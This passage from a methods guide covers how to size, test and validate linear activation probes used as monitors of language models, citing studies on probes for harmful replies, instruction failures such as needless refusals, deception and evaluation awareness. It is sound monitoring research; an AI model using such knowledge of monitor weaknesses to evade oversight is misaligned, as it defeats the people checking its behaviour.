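The second probe needs eight times as many examples to reach any given score. With k = 1, reaching 80% of the gain takes four times as many examples as reaching half of it, and reaching 90% takes nine times as many.

A simple rule is to stop labelling once doubling the data adds less than 0.01 AUROC. In the table's example, this happens at about 420 examples for the first probe and 3,400 for the second, when each is 0.02 below its final level. If the curve rises more slowly, the remaining gap is larger. It is about 0.01/(1 − 2^(−k)), or 0.034 for k = 0.5 and 0.063 for k = 0.25. Noise can also trigger the rule too early. In Checkervarty's data, the gain from one size to the next had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 even after averaging eight draws, so it is safer to wait for two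 gains in a row below 0.01.

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the probe's current AUROC. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks wrongly, which may be well worth doubling the number of labelled examples again.

### Three monitoring concepts with different needs

Checkervarty used learning curves to estimate how many synthetic conversations a monitoring probe needs. Four language models wrote 600 labelled conversations for each concept under each of two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave one example, while the detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test data. Checkervarty trained linear probes on activations from one layer of Gemma-3-27B-IT, using 10 to 590 of these conversations, and tested them on fourteen distributions totalling 6,462 conversations. Four distributions tested for high-stakes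 situations, four for harmful replies and six for replies that follow the user's instruction.

The table gives the AUROC with the detailed prompt, averaged over the four generators. The saturation point is the training-set size after which no doubling adds more than 0.01 AUROC. The last column gives the median over the fitted curves.

| Concept | n = 10 | n = 80 | n = 590 | Saturation point | Median half-gain size |
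|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 110–170 | 22 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 110–350 | 22 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 350 or more | 164 |

Probes for the first two concepts were close to their final level with 80 conversations, while instruction probes were still far below theirs. The order stayed the same with real training examples and broadly held on three smaller models, although the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, learned almost nothing about instruction following.

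The concept and test distribution accounted for 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size. The generator, the probed model and the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. Checkervarty also tried 118 ways to predict the half-gain size from the test data, such as using how well separated the classes were, and none predicted it better than the concept did.

These half-gain sizes are rough. Each fit has four parameters but uses only six or seven training-set sizes, and for a third of the curves that were not flat, the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. The median of 164 also leaves out 49 flat instruction curves, most or all of them from sets where the probe learned nothing, so it makes that concept look easier to learn than it was. The figure of 80 excludes the separate labelled set used for early stopping, which had 290 to 1,908 examples, depending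 on the concept.

Adding more conversations did not make up for their poor quality. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated instruction data from the general prompt, AUROC rose to 0.78 at 80 conversations, then fell to 0.71 at 590.

### How far one kind of example teaches the others

Instruction probes might need more data simply because they have six test distributions to learn instead of four. Checkervarty checked this with a coverage test. Each training example was of a kind that matched one of the test distributions. For instruction following, these kinds included needless refusals, answers that contradict a supplied document and replies that answer the previous question again. For each kind, Checkervarty compared the learning curves of probes trained on that kind alone, on the whole mixed set and on the mixed set without that kind.

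R and G summarise the comparison. R is the half-gain size of the mixed set divided by that of the kind alone. If examples of every kind are equally useful for learning any one kind, R is 1. If there are six equally common kinds and examples of one don't help with the others, only one mixed example in six is useful for any given kind, and R is 6. G is the share of the mixed set's gain that remains after removing the kind. T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others, so it doesn't require a learning curve. The table gives medians, so R may not equal the ratio of the two columns before it.

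| Concept and source | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, mixed set | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, generated | 7 | 8 | 1.2 | 95% | 0.98 |
| High-stakes, real | 12 | 16 | 1.5 | 95% | 0.87 |
| Harmful, generated | 7 | 18 | 2.1 | 90% | 0.86 |
| Harmful, real | 9 | 20 | 2.5 | 76% | 0.75 |
| Instruction, generated | 11 | 117 | 5.3 | 67% | 0.80 |
| Instruction, real | 17 | 75 | 4.7 | 51% | 0.59 |

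A single kind of instruction failure is not much harder to learn than a single kind of high-stakes situation. On generated data, the instruction probe's half-gain size was only 1.6 times that of the other two concepts for examples of its own kind, but about ten times theirs for the mixed set. The mixed set requires more examples mostly because the instruction probe transfers poorly between kinds of failure. A probe trained on needless refusals does poorly at detecting contradicted documents, while one trained on medical notes already detects high-stakes requests to a chatbot.

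Since T is cheap to measure, Checkervarty suggests estimating R from it. With K kinds,

R ≈ 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

which gives 1 when transfer is perfect (T = 1) and K when it is at chance (T = 0.5). The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of 14 distributions with real examples, but only 8 of 13 with generated ones. It did worst where it matters most. For generated instruction data, it gave 3.0 instead of 6.3. Transfer between kinds was higher among generated examples than among real ones for all three concepts, perhaps because one model's writing style makes the kinds look more alike than they are. A few dozen real examples would therefore give a more trustworthy T.

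### A handful of positives and thousands of negatives

The total number of labels is a misleading measure of sample size when positives are scarce. The earlier formula for unequal classes, 4/(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), gives the equivalent number of balanced examples. With ten positives, this is 20 for ten negatives and about 36 for 100, and it never exceeds 40. About ten negatives per positive therefore give most of the benefit of adding negatives, at least for a difference-of-means probe.

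Statistical theory for rare events supports the same conclusion. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proved that information grows with the number of positives, not the total number of examples, and that discarding many negatives may lose no information. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (2026) adds that enough negatives must remain. One negative per positive is too few by the formula above.

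Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this on probes. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives. The larger sets had 1,750 ordinary emails as negatives for spam detection on Gemma-2-9b, and 340 honest answers for the MASK honesty benchmark on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table gives the average change from using the extra negatives, for the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Recall is measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

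| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

The extra negatives helped most with ten positives or fewer. With 50 or more, the learning curve is flatter, so the same proportional increase in effective sample size raises AUROC less. Recall on MASK still rose by about four points when AUROC had almost stopped changing, so a monitor with a strict false-alarm limit may benefit from more labels even after its AUROC curve looks flat.

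The SMS rows are for the spam probes, which were trained on emails and tested on text messages. The extra negatives slightly lowered recall, possibly because training on 1,750 company emails fits the probe closely to ordinary company email, which is of little use for recognising ordinary text messages. This suggests collecting negatives from several sources when the deployment traffic is uncertain.

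Larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer positive examples to reach the same score, with some exceptions. The spam task may have been easier than classifying unfiltered emails, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked directly.

### Synthetic copies of scarce positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried giving GPT-4o-mini a few real spam emails as examples and asking it to generate more. For the five best probe designs, doubling the number of positives with these synthetic emails worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling worked best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, especially when there were very few real emails.

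The design effect from the section on splitting explains why adding synthetic examples helps less and less. Suppose each of five real positives gets synthetic variants whose noise has a correlation of 0.5 with the original's. Doubling the set to 10 examples is then equivalent to having 6.7 independent positives, and expanding it to 50 is equivalent to having 9.1, but no number of variants can bring the equivalent above 10.

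This explains a plateau but not a decline. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes begin to overfit to GPT-4o-mini's style. Only the positive examples in their setup were synthetic, so the style was a clue to the label. Generating the negatives with the same model, as Checkervarty did, should remove much of that clue.

Probes on SAE latents kept improving even with ten and twenty times as many positives. Probes that compare an activation with each class average got much worse, probably because many similar copies shift the positive average towards them. On the SMS messages, three to five times as many positives tended to help, but larger increases did not help consistently.

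### A plateau near 500 labels

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained probes to predict which of two replies people prefer, then used the probes to label up to 50,000 further pairs for training the language model. With 250 human labels for the probe, the trained model won or tied against its earlier version in about 77% of comparisons. With 500 labels, it did so in about 81%, and 1,000 labels added little more.

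These percentages describe the final language model, which is several steps removed from the probe, so the plateau is weak evidence that the probe's own accuracy had stopped rising. In one set of experiments, the method with 500 labels did about as well as training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

Noisy labels limit how much more data can help. On the HH-RLHF dataset, the probes chose the preferred reply 58–62% of the time, and human annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif take this to mean that the probes are close to the highest accuracy the labels allow, but that ceiling may be higher. If annotators are equally unsure about every pair, 63% agreement means that each picks the more popular reply about 75% of the time, so a probe that always picked that reply would match an annotator's choice about 75% of the time. The ceiling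 is 63% only if annotators all agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

### More examples or more kinds

Someone with a budget for 100 labels and five kinds of case can label 100 examples of one kind or 20 of each. Suppose every kind has a half-gain size of 10 and k = 1. If labels of one kind don't help on the others, the first plan achieves 91% of the possible gain on one kind and nothing on the other four, an average of 18%. The second achieves 67% on all five. If a label of any kind helps equally on all five, both plans achieve 91%. Spreading the labels is therefore safer when it is unknown how well training on one kind transfers to the others, unless examples of new kinds cost much more.

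*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known evidence that training on more datasets helps probes generalise. A logistic probe trained only on the TruthfulQA dataset was right 82% of the time on that dataset but 54% on eight others, where chance is 50%. Training on about 40 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to roughly 70%, and 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800. However, Liu and colleagues used another 100 labelled examples from each dataset to choose which attention heads the probes took as input, so the 10-example probes needed 110 per dataset in total.

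In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) varied the number of data families from 1 to 28 for probes that detect deception. With 15,000 or more training examples, this changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015. Checkervarty's coverage test may reconcile the two results, since extra kinds of data help only to the extent that the existing kinds don't already cover them.

Telling a generator which kinds of conversation to write is an easy way to make the training set more varied. With 590 conversations, Checkervarty's detailed prompt raised the AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generators, but by at most 0.03 for harmful replies. Part of that gain comes from matching the test data, which is possible only for someone who can describe the traffic in advance.

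### Planning a labelling budget

The following procedure starts small and buys labels in batches:

1. List the kinds of case the probe will meet, and set aside test examples of each. The test set must be large enough to detect the gains in question.
2. Label about 20 training examples of each kind, half of them positive. If positives are rare, use all of them and about ten negatives for each.
3. Train a probe on each kind, score it on the others and average the AUROCs to get T. Use T to estimate R.
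4. Multiply R by a half-gain size of 7 to 17 examples per kind, the range of Checkervarty's medians, for a first guess at the half-gain size of the mixed set.
5. Draw the learning curve, look at the score for each kind separately, and spend the next batch mainly on the weakest kinds.
6. Stop when two doublings in a row each add less than 0.01 AUROC, or when the next doubling costs more than its expected gain is worth.

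With five kinds and T = 0.8, R is about 2.6. If each kind has a half-gain size of 12, the mixed set's half-gain size is about 31, and reaching 90% of the gain takes about 280 examples if k = 1. Checkervarty considers the estimate of R accurate only to within a factor of two or three, so the number needed could be anywhere from 90 to 840, which is still precise enough for rough planning of the labelling work.

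The procedure does not guarantee that the final level will be good enough. Checkervarty's instruction probes levelled off at a median AUROC of 0.84 when trained on generated examples of a single kind, but reached about 1.00 with real examples of the same kind. More generated examples would not have closed that gap, but prompts written from real samples raised the level in some cases, by up to 0.23.

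It also doesn't cover kinds of conversation missing from the list in the first step. A learning curve for the TruthfulQA probe could have levelled off at 82% with no sign that the probe would score 54% elsewhere. If deployment brings new kinds of conversation, someone has to label examples of them to find out whether the old labels still suffice.

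## Checking a score against chance, controls and its own uncertainty

A held-out AUROC of 0.85 can come from a lucky test set, a search over many layers or a cue as simple as prompt length. The table lists checks for explanations like these, in the order it makes sense to run them.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, computed by group | The score is high only because the test set is small | Any bias in how the researcher chose the probe |
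| Shuffled-label permutation test | The procedure would score as well on labels unrelated to the activations | Wording, length and other cues that go with the label |
| Classifier on plain text or prompt length | Those simple cues explain the whole score | Cues that the text classifier can't use |
| Same probe on an untrained network | The score doesn't depend on what the network learned | Whether the network uses the property |
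| Positive control | A low score only reflects a probe too weak to find anything | Signals weaker than the control |

### Sampling error

With m independent test examples and a true accuracy of p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. At 90% accuracy, the interval is ±6 points with 100 test examples and ±2 points with 1,000.

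The formula is unreliable for small test sets and for scores near 100%. For 29 correct answers out of 30, it gives an upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics libraries offer, runs from 83% to 99%.

The number of examples in the rarer class limits the precision of an AUROC estimate. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.90 has an interval of about ±0.06 with 50 positives and 50 negatives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, the interval is about ±0.09, although the test set is ten times larger.

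A monitor's perfect test record is also weaker evidence than it looks. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations has a 5% chance of flagging none out of 300, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Zero false alarms in 300 negatives therefore only shows, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%, or 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. With no false alarms in m negatives, the bound is roughly 3/m, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives. Similarly, catching all ten positives in a test set only shows that recall is above about 74%.

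All these figures assume independent examples. If the 300 negatives are ten near-identical variants of each of 30 texts, the bound on the false-positive rate is about 10%.

### Bootstrapping by group

When test examples come in groups, the bootstrap gives an interval without a formula:

1. Draw as many groups as the test set has, at random and with replacement, so that some groups appear twice and others not at all.
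2. Pool the examples in the drawn groups, with the scores that the probe has already given them, and compute the AUROC.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Drawing single examples instead of groups makes the interval too narrow. Suppose 1,000 test examples form 100 groups of ten, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect used earlier makes the test set equivalent to about 180 independent examples, so the interval at 90% accuracy is ±4.4 points rather than ±1.9.

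To compare two classifiers, one computes the difference between their scores in each draw. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) did this with 10,000 draws of whole families of related prompts and found that a probe was 17.4 points less accurate than a text baseline, with an interval of 12.9 to 22.0 points.

The bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. With eight, as in XSTest, the interval for an average is about a fifth too narrow. The bootstrap also keeps the probe fixed, so it measures how this probe would do on other test examples, not how much the score would change with a different training set.

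### Why fold scores are not independent

The spread of cross-validation scores is an unreliable measure of uncertainty because the scores are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their examples, so the probes tend to make the same mistakes. Each example is also used for testing in one round and for training in the other four.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can correct for this without bias for every possible data distribution. With n examples and k folds, the variance of the average error is

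[σ² + (n/k − 1)ω + (n − n/k)γ] / n

where σ² is the variance of the error on one example, ω is the covariance between errors in the same fold and γ is the covariance between errors in different folds. Small covariances matter because there are so many pairs. With 100 examples, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two errors doubles the variance. A single run can't reveal this, because a fluctuation that all the errors share moves their average without spreading them out.

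In *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a case close to a small probing study, with 90 examples and 1,000 features, four of which mattered. They trained an L1-penalised logistic regression with a fixed penalty. Cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. To miss it only 10% of the time, they needed to be about 1.6 times wider.

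They also showed that cross-validation really estimates the average error of models trained on other samples of the same size, not the error of the fitted model. For unpenalised least squares with Gaussian noise, they proved that the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error, given the features. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals, the true error depends only on the fitted weights, and the residuals and weights are independent in this setting. An unusually good cross-validation score is therefore no reason to think that this particular fit is unusually good.

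Their remedy is a form of nested cross-validation that estimates uncertainty instead of choosing settings. It repeatedly compares an inner cross-validation estimate with the error on a fold held out from that estimate. The typical difference between the two, minus the part due to the fold's small size, determines the width of the interval. In their experiments, this brought the coverage close to the intended level.

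Tsatsos took a simpler approach with the eight XSTest folds, where any two training sets share six of their seven groups. He called the intervals "nominal" and relied on agreement between four model families and on separate prompts from other benchmarks.

### Small samples in brain imaging

Researchers who classify brain scans also have many features and few examples. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found a median sample size of 89 across 642 such studies. From simulations and real scans, he estimated that cross-validated accuracy falls within 15 percentage points of the true accuracy in 90% of cases with 30 samples, within 10 points with 100, within 6 with 300 and within 3 with 1,000. In his simulations, intervals based on the spread between folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

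Varoquaux also showed that trying many classifiers on a small sample can produce a false success. He took scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other session, so that no classifier should have beaten 50%. He ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. Their accuracy ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but one combination reached 71% with only four. Anyone who tries several layers, pooling methods and penalties on a small set of labels runs the same risk.

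Published results fit this pattern. In most of the reviews that Varoquaux combined, studies with fewer samples reported higher accuracy. Larger studies may have been less accurate because their patients were more varied, but selective publication of lucky results would also produce this trend.

### The shuffled-label permutation test

A permutation test measures how well the whole procedure scores when the labels have nothing to do with the activations:

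1. Run the complete procedure on the real labels, including the choice of layer and penalty, and record the held-out score.
2. Shuffle the labels and leave the activations as they are.
3. Run the complete procedure again on the shuffled labels, repeating every choice.
4. Do this for, say, 999 shuffles.
5. Compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + the number of shuffles).

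If 4 of the 999 shuffles match or beat the real score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

Skipping the repeated choices in the third step can make a chance result look significant. Suppose a researcher scores probes at 80 layers on 200 balanced validation examples and reports the best one. With random labels, each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the best of 80 independent scores averages about 58.6%. If the shuffles use only the winning layer, their scores centre on 50%, and a score of 58.6% gets a p-value of about 0.008 even though the labels were random. If every shuffle repeats the search, the shuffled scores also centre on 58.6%, and the result is no longer significant.

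The same applies to feature selection. In the earlier example with 50,000 noise features, reusing the 100 selected features for every shuffle would make the false 98% look highly significant.

When all the examples in a group have the same label, the shuffle should move labels between whole groups. This also exposes a leaky split. In the example with ten paraphrases of each of 200 texts, a probe tested on paraphrases of its training texts would score nearly 100% even after this shuffle, because it only has to recognise the text. Shuffling the labels of individual paraphrases would hide the leak, because paraphrases of the same text would get different labels. For contrast pairs, the shuffle should swap the two labels in about half of the pairs, chosen at random.

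A small number of groups limits how small the p-value can be. With four positive and four negative groups, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect score can't give an exact p-value below 1/70, or about 0.014.

Refitting the probe on shuffled labels takes a moderate amount of computation, since the language model never has to process the texts again. Ridge-penalised least squares takes very little, because the matrix to be inverted depends only on the activations and is the same for every shuffle. With a slower procedure, 99 shuffles are enough to reach a p-value as low as 0.01.

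A shuffle also protects against a wrong assumption about chance. Sion planned to count a pair of prompts as a success if the probe was right on both, and took chance to be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. But the correct answers in each pair were opposites, so a probe that always gave opposite answers, assigned at random, would be right on both half the time. In a simulation of this case, the planned test gave a false positive in every dataset. Sion noticed this before collecting the data and switched to accuracy on single prompts, with a test that randomly flips the sign of each family's result. The new test's simulated false-positive rate was 2.2% to 2.5%, in line with the intended 2.5%.

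A small p-value doesn't mean that the probe is useful. With 10,000 balanced test examples, 52% accuracy is highly significant but barely better than chance. A small p-value also doesn't show what the probe has learned. If deceptive replies are longer than honest ones, a probe that detects only length can score much higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and the labels.

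A restricted shuffle can control for one such cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning restores the correct answer when patched in elsewhere. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position, which preserves that cue. The real probes beat the controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B. The controls reused the real probes' penalties, and retuning the penalties for the controls might have narrowed the gap.

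### Control tasks

Before researchers used probes to monitor models, they mostly used them to study grammar, and worried mainly that a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. They then trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

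Accuracy alone can mislead, as results on one layer of ELMo, an early language model, showed. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

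A permutation test shuffles the labels, so what a probe learns from them doesn't help it on new examples, and held-out accuracy falls to chance. A control task instead gives each word a random tag that stays the same in training and testing. A probe that memorises the tag for "cat" can therefore tag "cat" correctly in new sentences. The control score measures the probe's capacity to memorise, not whether its score on the real task could be due to luck.

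*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but describes control tasks simply as random labels for the inputs. If every input is a different statement, nothing the probe memorises applies to the test set. Control accuracy is then at chance, and selectivity adds no information beyond the ordinary accuracy. A control task needs units that recur across the training and test sets, such as words, city names or templates.

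In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means preferring probes that are bad at memorising. Knowing a language involves much memorising, so they saw no reason to penalise it. In their view, a probe estimates how much information the activations contain about a property, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate. They proposed comparing that probe with one trained on vectors that represent each word without its context. For part-of-speech tags, the activations of multilingual BERT beat these vectors in only five of eleven languages.

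Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument implies that if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. The interesting property must then be how easily a probe can extract that information, but they did not define ease of extraction.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its probe, which trains a prompt for the language model instead of a classifier on the activations, scored 74.48% on a control task. This made it look unselective, although other tests suggested the opposite. The language model itself may help with the control task, because its activations encode which word they belong to.

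For linear probes with few labels, control tasks are now mainly of historical interest, because held-out tests already expose memorised training labels.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned ease of extraction into a number. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them using as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on it, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With K classes and block ends t₁, t₂, … , t_S, the total is

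t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | probe trained on the first tᵢ)

Suppose Alice sends 160 balanced yes/no labels in blocks that end at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160. The first ten labels take 10 bits. If the later blocks take 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 bits per label, the total is 85 bits instead of 160. The sum is the area under a learning curve drawn with log loss, so a probe that learns from few examples gets a short code.

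On ELMo's word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). The description length was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits), which is the correct order. Across the 10 probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, accuracy was higher for the random tags in 8, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all 10.

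The method is less suited to small datasets. Voita and Titov had 950,000 training labels, so their first block of 0.1% contained 950. With only 160 labels in total, the code length depends heavily on which examples come first. It also depends on the quality of the probe's probabilities, so an overconfident, unpenalised probe can have a very long code even if it ranks examples well. The ranking of two layers can change with the number of labels, since a layer whose probe improves quickly but levels off early may rank higher at 100 labels and lower at 10,000. Plotting the learning curve shows these effects more clearly than reporting the area under it.

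### Text and length baselines

A classifier trained only on the text shows how much of a probe's score can be matched without activations. It is usually a logistic regression on counts of the words or short character sequences in each text, with less weight given to common ones. It should use the same data splits and receive the same amount of tuning as the probe.

On XSTest, Tsatsos found that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier and 0.508 for prompt length. XSTest's matched wording handicaps the text classifier. On prompts from OR-Bench, the same text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B was ahead by only 0.03, with overlapping intervals. A probe's advantage over a text classifier therefore depends on the test set, so it is worth measuring on more than one.

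In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with simpler baselines. The probe distinguished test prompts from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation. But the baselines rule out only length and special characters as explanations, and a classifier trained on word counts would have been a harder test. They also chose the probe's layer from 80 by its AUROC on the same dataset, but did no such search for the random direction.

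If a text classifier scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is no longer evidence that it detects anything deeper than the wording. The probe may still be detecting a deeper property that correlates with the wording, but the text classifier gets the same score and takes less compute to run.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe's score on its activations shows how much of the score on a trained network comes from the input and the architecture. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word embeddings with random matrices. Probes on the first layer above the embeddings still identified 95.7% of parts of speech, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. For phrase types, which depend more on context, the scores were 77.6% with random weights and 86.4% with trained ones.

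Random layers do well because they mix the input without destroying much of it. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026), Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt develop this into a general objection to reading too much into probes. They state a consequence of classical theory that, given enough random nonlinear features, some linear readout can predict almost any reasonably smooth function of the input to any desired accuracy. Unlike a probe that fits random labels, this readout also works on new examples, so a held-out test does not reveal the problem.

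A probe can therefore succeed in two very different situations. In one, which they call a linear world model, the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations. In the other, the property is one of countless things that a linear probe can read from a rich, curved representation, and most of that representation has nothing to do with the property. They propose three further measurements to tell these situations apart.

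The first is reverse predictivity. Instead of predicting the factors z from the activations f, one predicts the activations from the factors and measures the share of variance explained:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − Wz − c‖² / E‖f − E f‖²

where W and c are the best linear fit. In the two-class model with 5,000 features and ‖μ‖ = 2, the ideal probe is right 97.7% of the time, yet the label explains only 4/5,004 of the variance, or 0.08%. The number needs context, because r independent factors can't explain more than the r strongest principal components contain. In this example that ceiling is 5/5,004, so the label reaches 80% of what is possible for a single factor.

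Spectral concentration measures whether the strongest components belong to the factors. To compute it, one keeps the r strongest components, rescales them to equal variance, and averages the share of each that the factors predict. The third measurement is transfer, which is how well a probe trained under one condition works under another where the factors mean the same thing.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tried these measurements on small networks whose inputs encoded two known factors. With random weights, an ordinary probe recovered both factors almost perfectly once the network had about 100 features, but R²_rev was about 0.2 at 1,024 features. Training a network to report the factors raised R²_rev to 0.78, and adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised it to 0.99. The ordinary probe's R² was 1.00 for both trained networks, so it could not distinguish them.

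They then drew 20,000 cartoon scenes of people and animals, half in an underwater style and half in a Western style, and probed the image model DINOv3 for 12 position coordinates. The table compares DINOv3 with the same architecture before training. The first four rows use the model's 768-feature summary vector, and the last two use the average over image patches.

| Measurement | Trained | Untrained |
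|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| R²_rev | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| R²_rev as a share of its ceiling (underwater scenes) | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Share of the 32 strongest components, rescaled | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Correlation with true position, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true position, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The 0.33 in the first row is partly due to the penalty. Both probes used the same fixed ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights on the untrained network's features more because those features vary less. The untrained network reached 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. An untrained baseline with a badly tuned penalty can therefore make training look more important than it is.

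Training clearly adds structure, but even the best image models the study tested were far from a linear world model. Probes decoded position better from larger DINOv3 models, although position accounted for a smaller share of those models' variance. Results for photographs of faces were similar to those for the cartoons. On some simpler benchmarks, the untrained network had a higher R²_rev than the trained one, partly because nearly all its variation lay in a few directions.

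Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. Low scores can also occur when a real, useful signal lies in a direction along which activations vary little, or when a property is encoded along a curve. The study covered only image models. The transfer test matters most for a monitor, which needs accurate scores on new data regardless of the label's share of the variance. All three measurements are relevant to a claim about how a network organises its knowledge, as is a properly tuned untrained baseline.

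### Positive controls

A low score needs checking as much as a high one, because the activations may lack the information or the probe may be unable to extract it. A positive control distinguishes these explanations by testing the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, on information the activations are known to contain.

Sion's November 2026 study shows what can go wrong without one. Each prompt described a small graph with two branches, and Gemma-4-31B had to choose the branch with the better reward. Sion trained a probe to read a state on the branch the model did not choose, using 5,376 features from just before the answer. The probe compared a linear projection of the activation with the embeddings of six candidate labels. Sion chose its settings using 2,625 training examples, then retrained it on 3,480 before the final test.

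On the sealed test set, the probe identified the state in both prompts of a pair 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for independent guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. Later checks showed that the probe couldn't even identify labels printed in the prompt for the chosen branch. Ordinary linear probes on the same activations predicted the model's choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the activations were informative and the probe design was at fault. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model fails to represent the path it rejected.

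Sion redesigned both the task and the probe, and this time fixed a positive control in advance. Sion would draw a conclusion about the rejected branch only if the probe could identify the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, at least 80% of the time. The probe was correct 39.9% of the time. Its accuracy on the rejected branch was 47.9%, where chance was 50%, and Sion classified that result as inconclusive.

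Using a different layer raised accuracy on the control to 75.2%, and the learning curve was still rising. Sion therefore added 3,000 prompts, chose the layer by its score on the positive control, and evaluated the probe on new families of prompts. The positive control passed at 88.6%. A second control, which involved predicting how the chosen branch continued, reached 75.6%. Accuracy on the rejected branch was 52.1% (interval 48.0% to 55.7%, p = 0.18).

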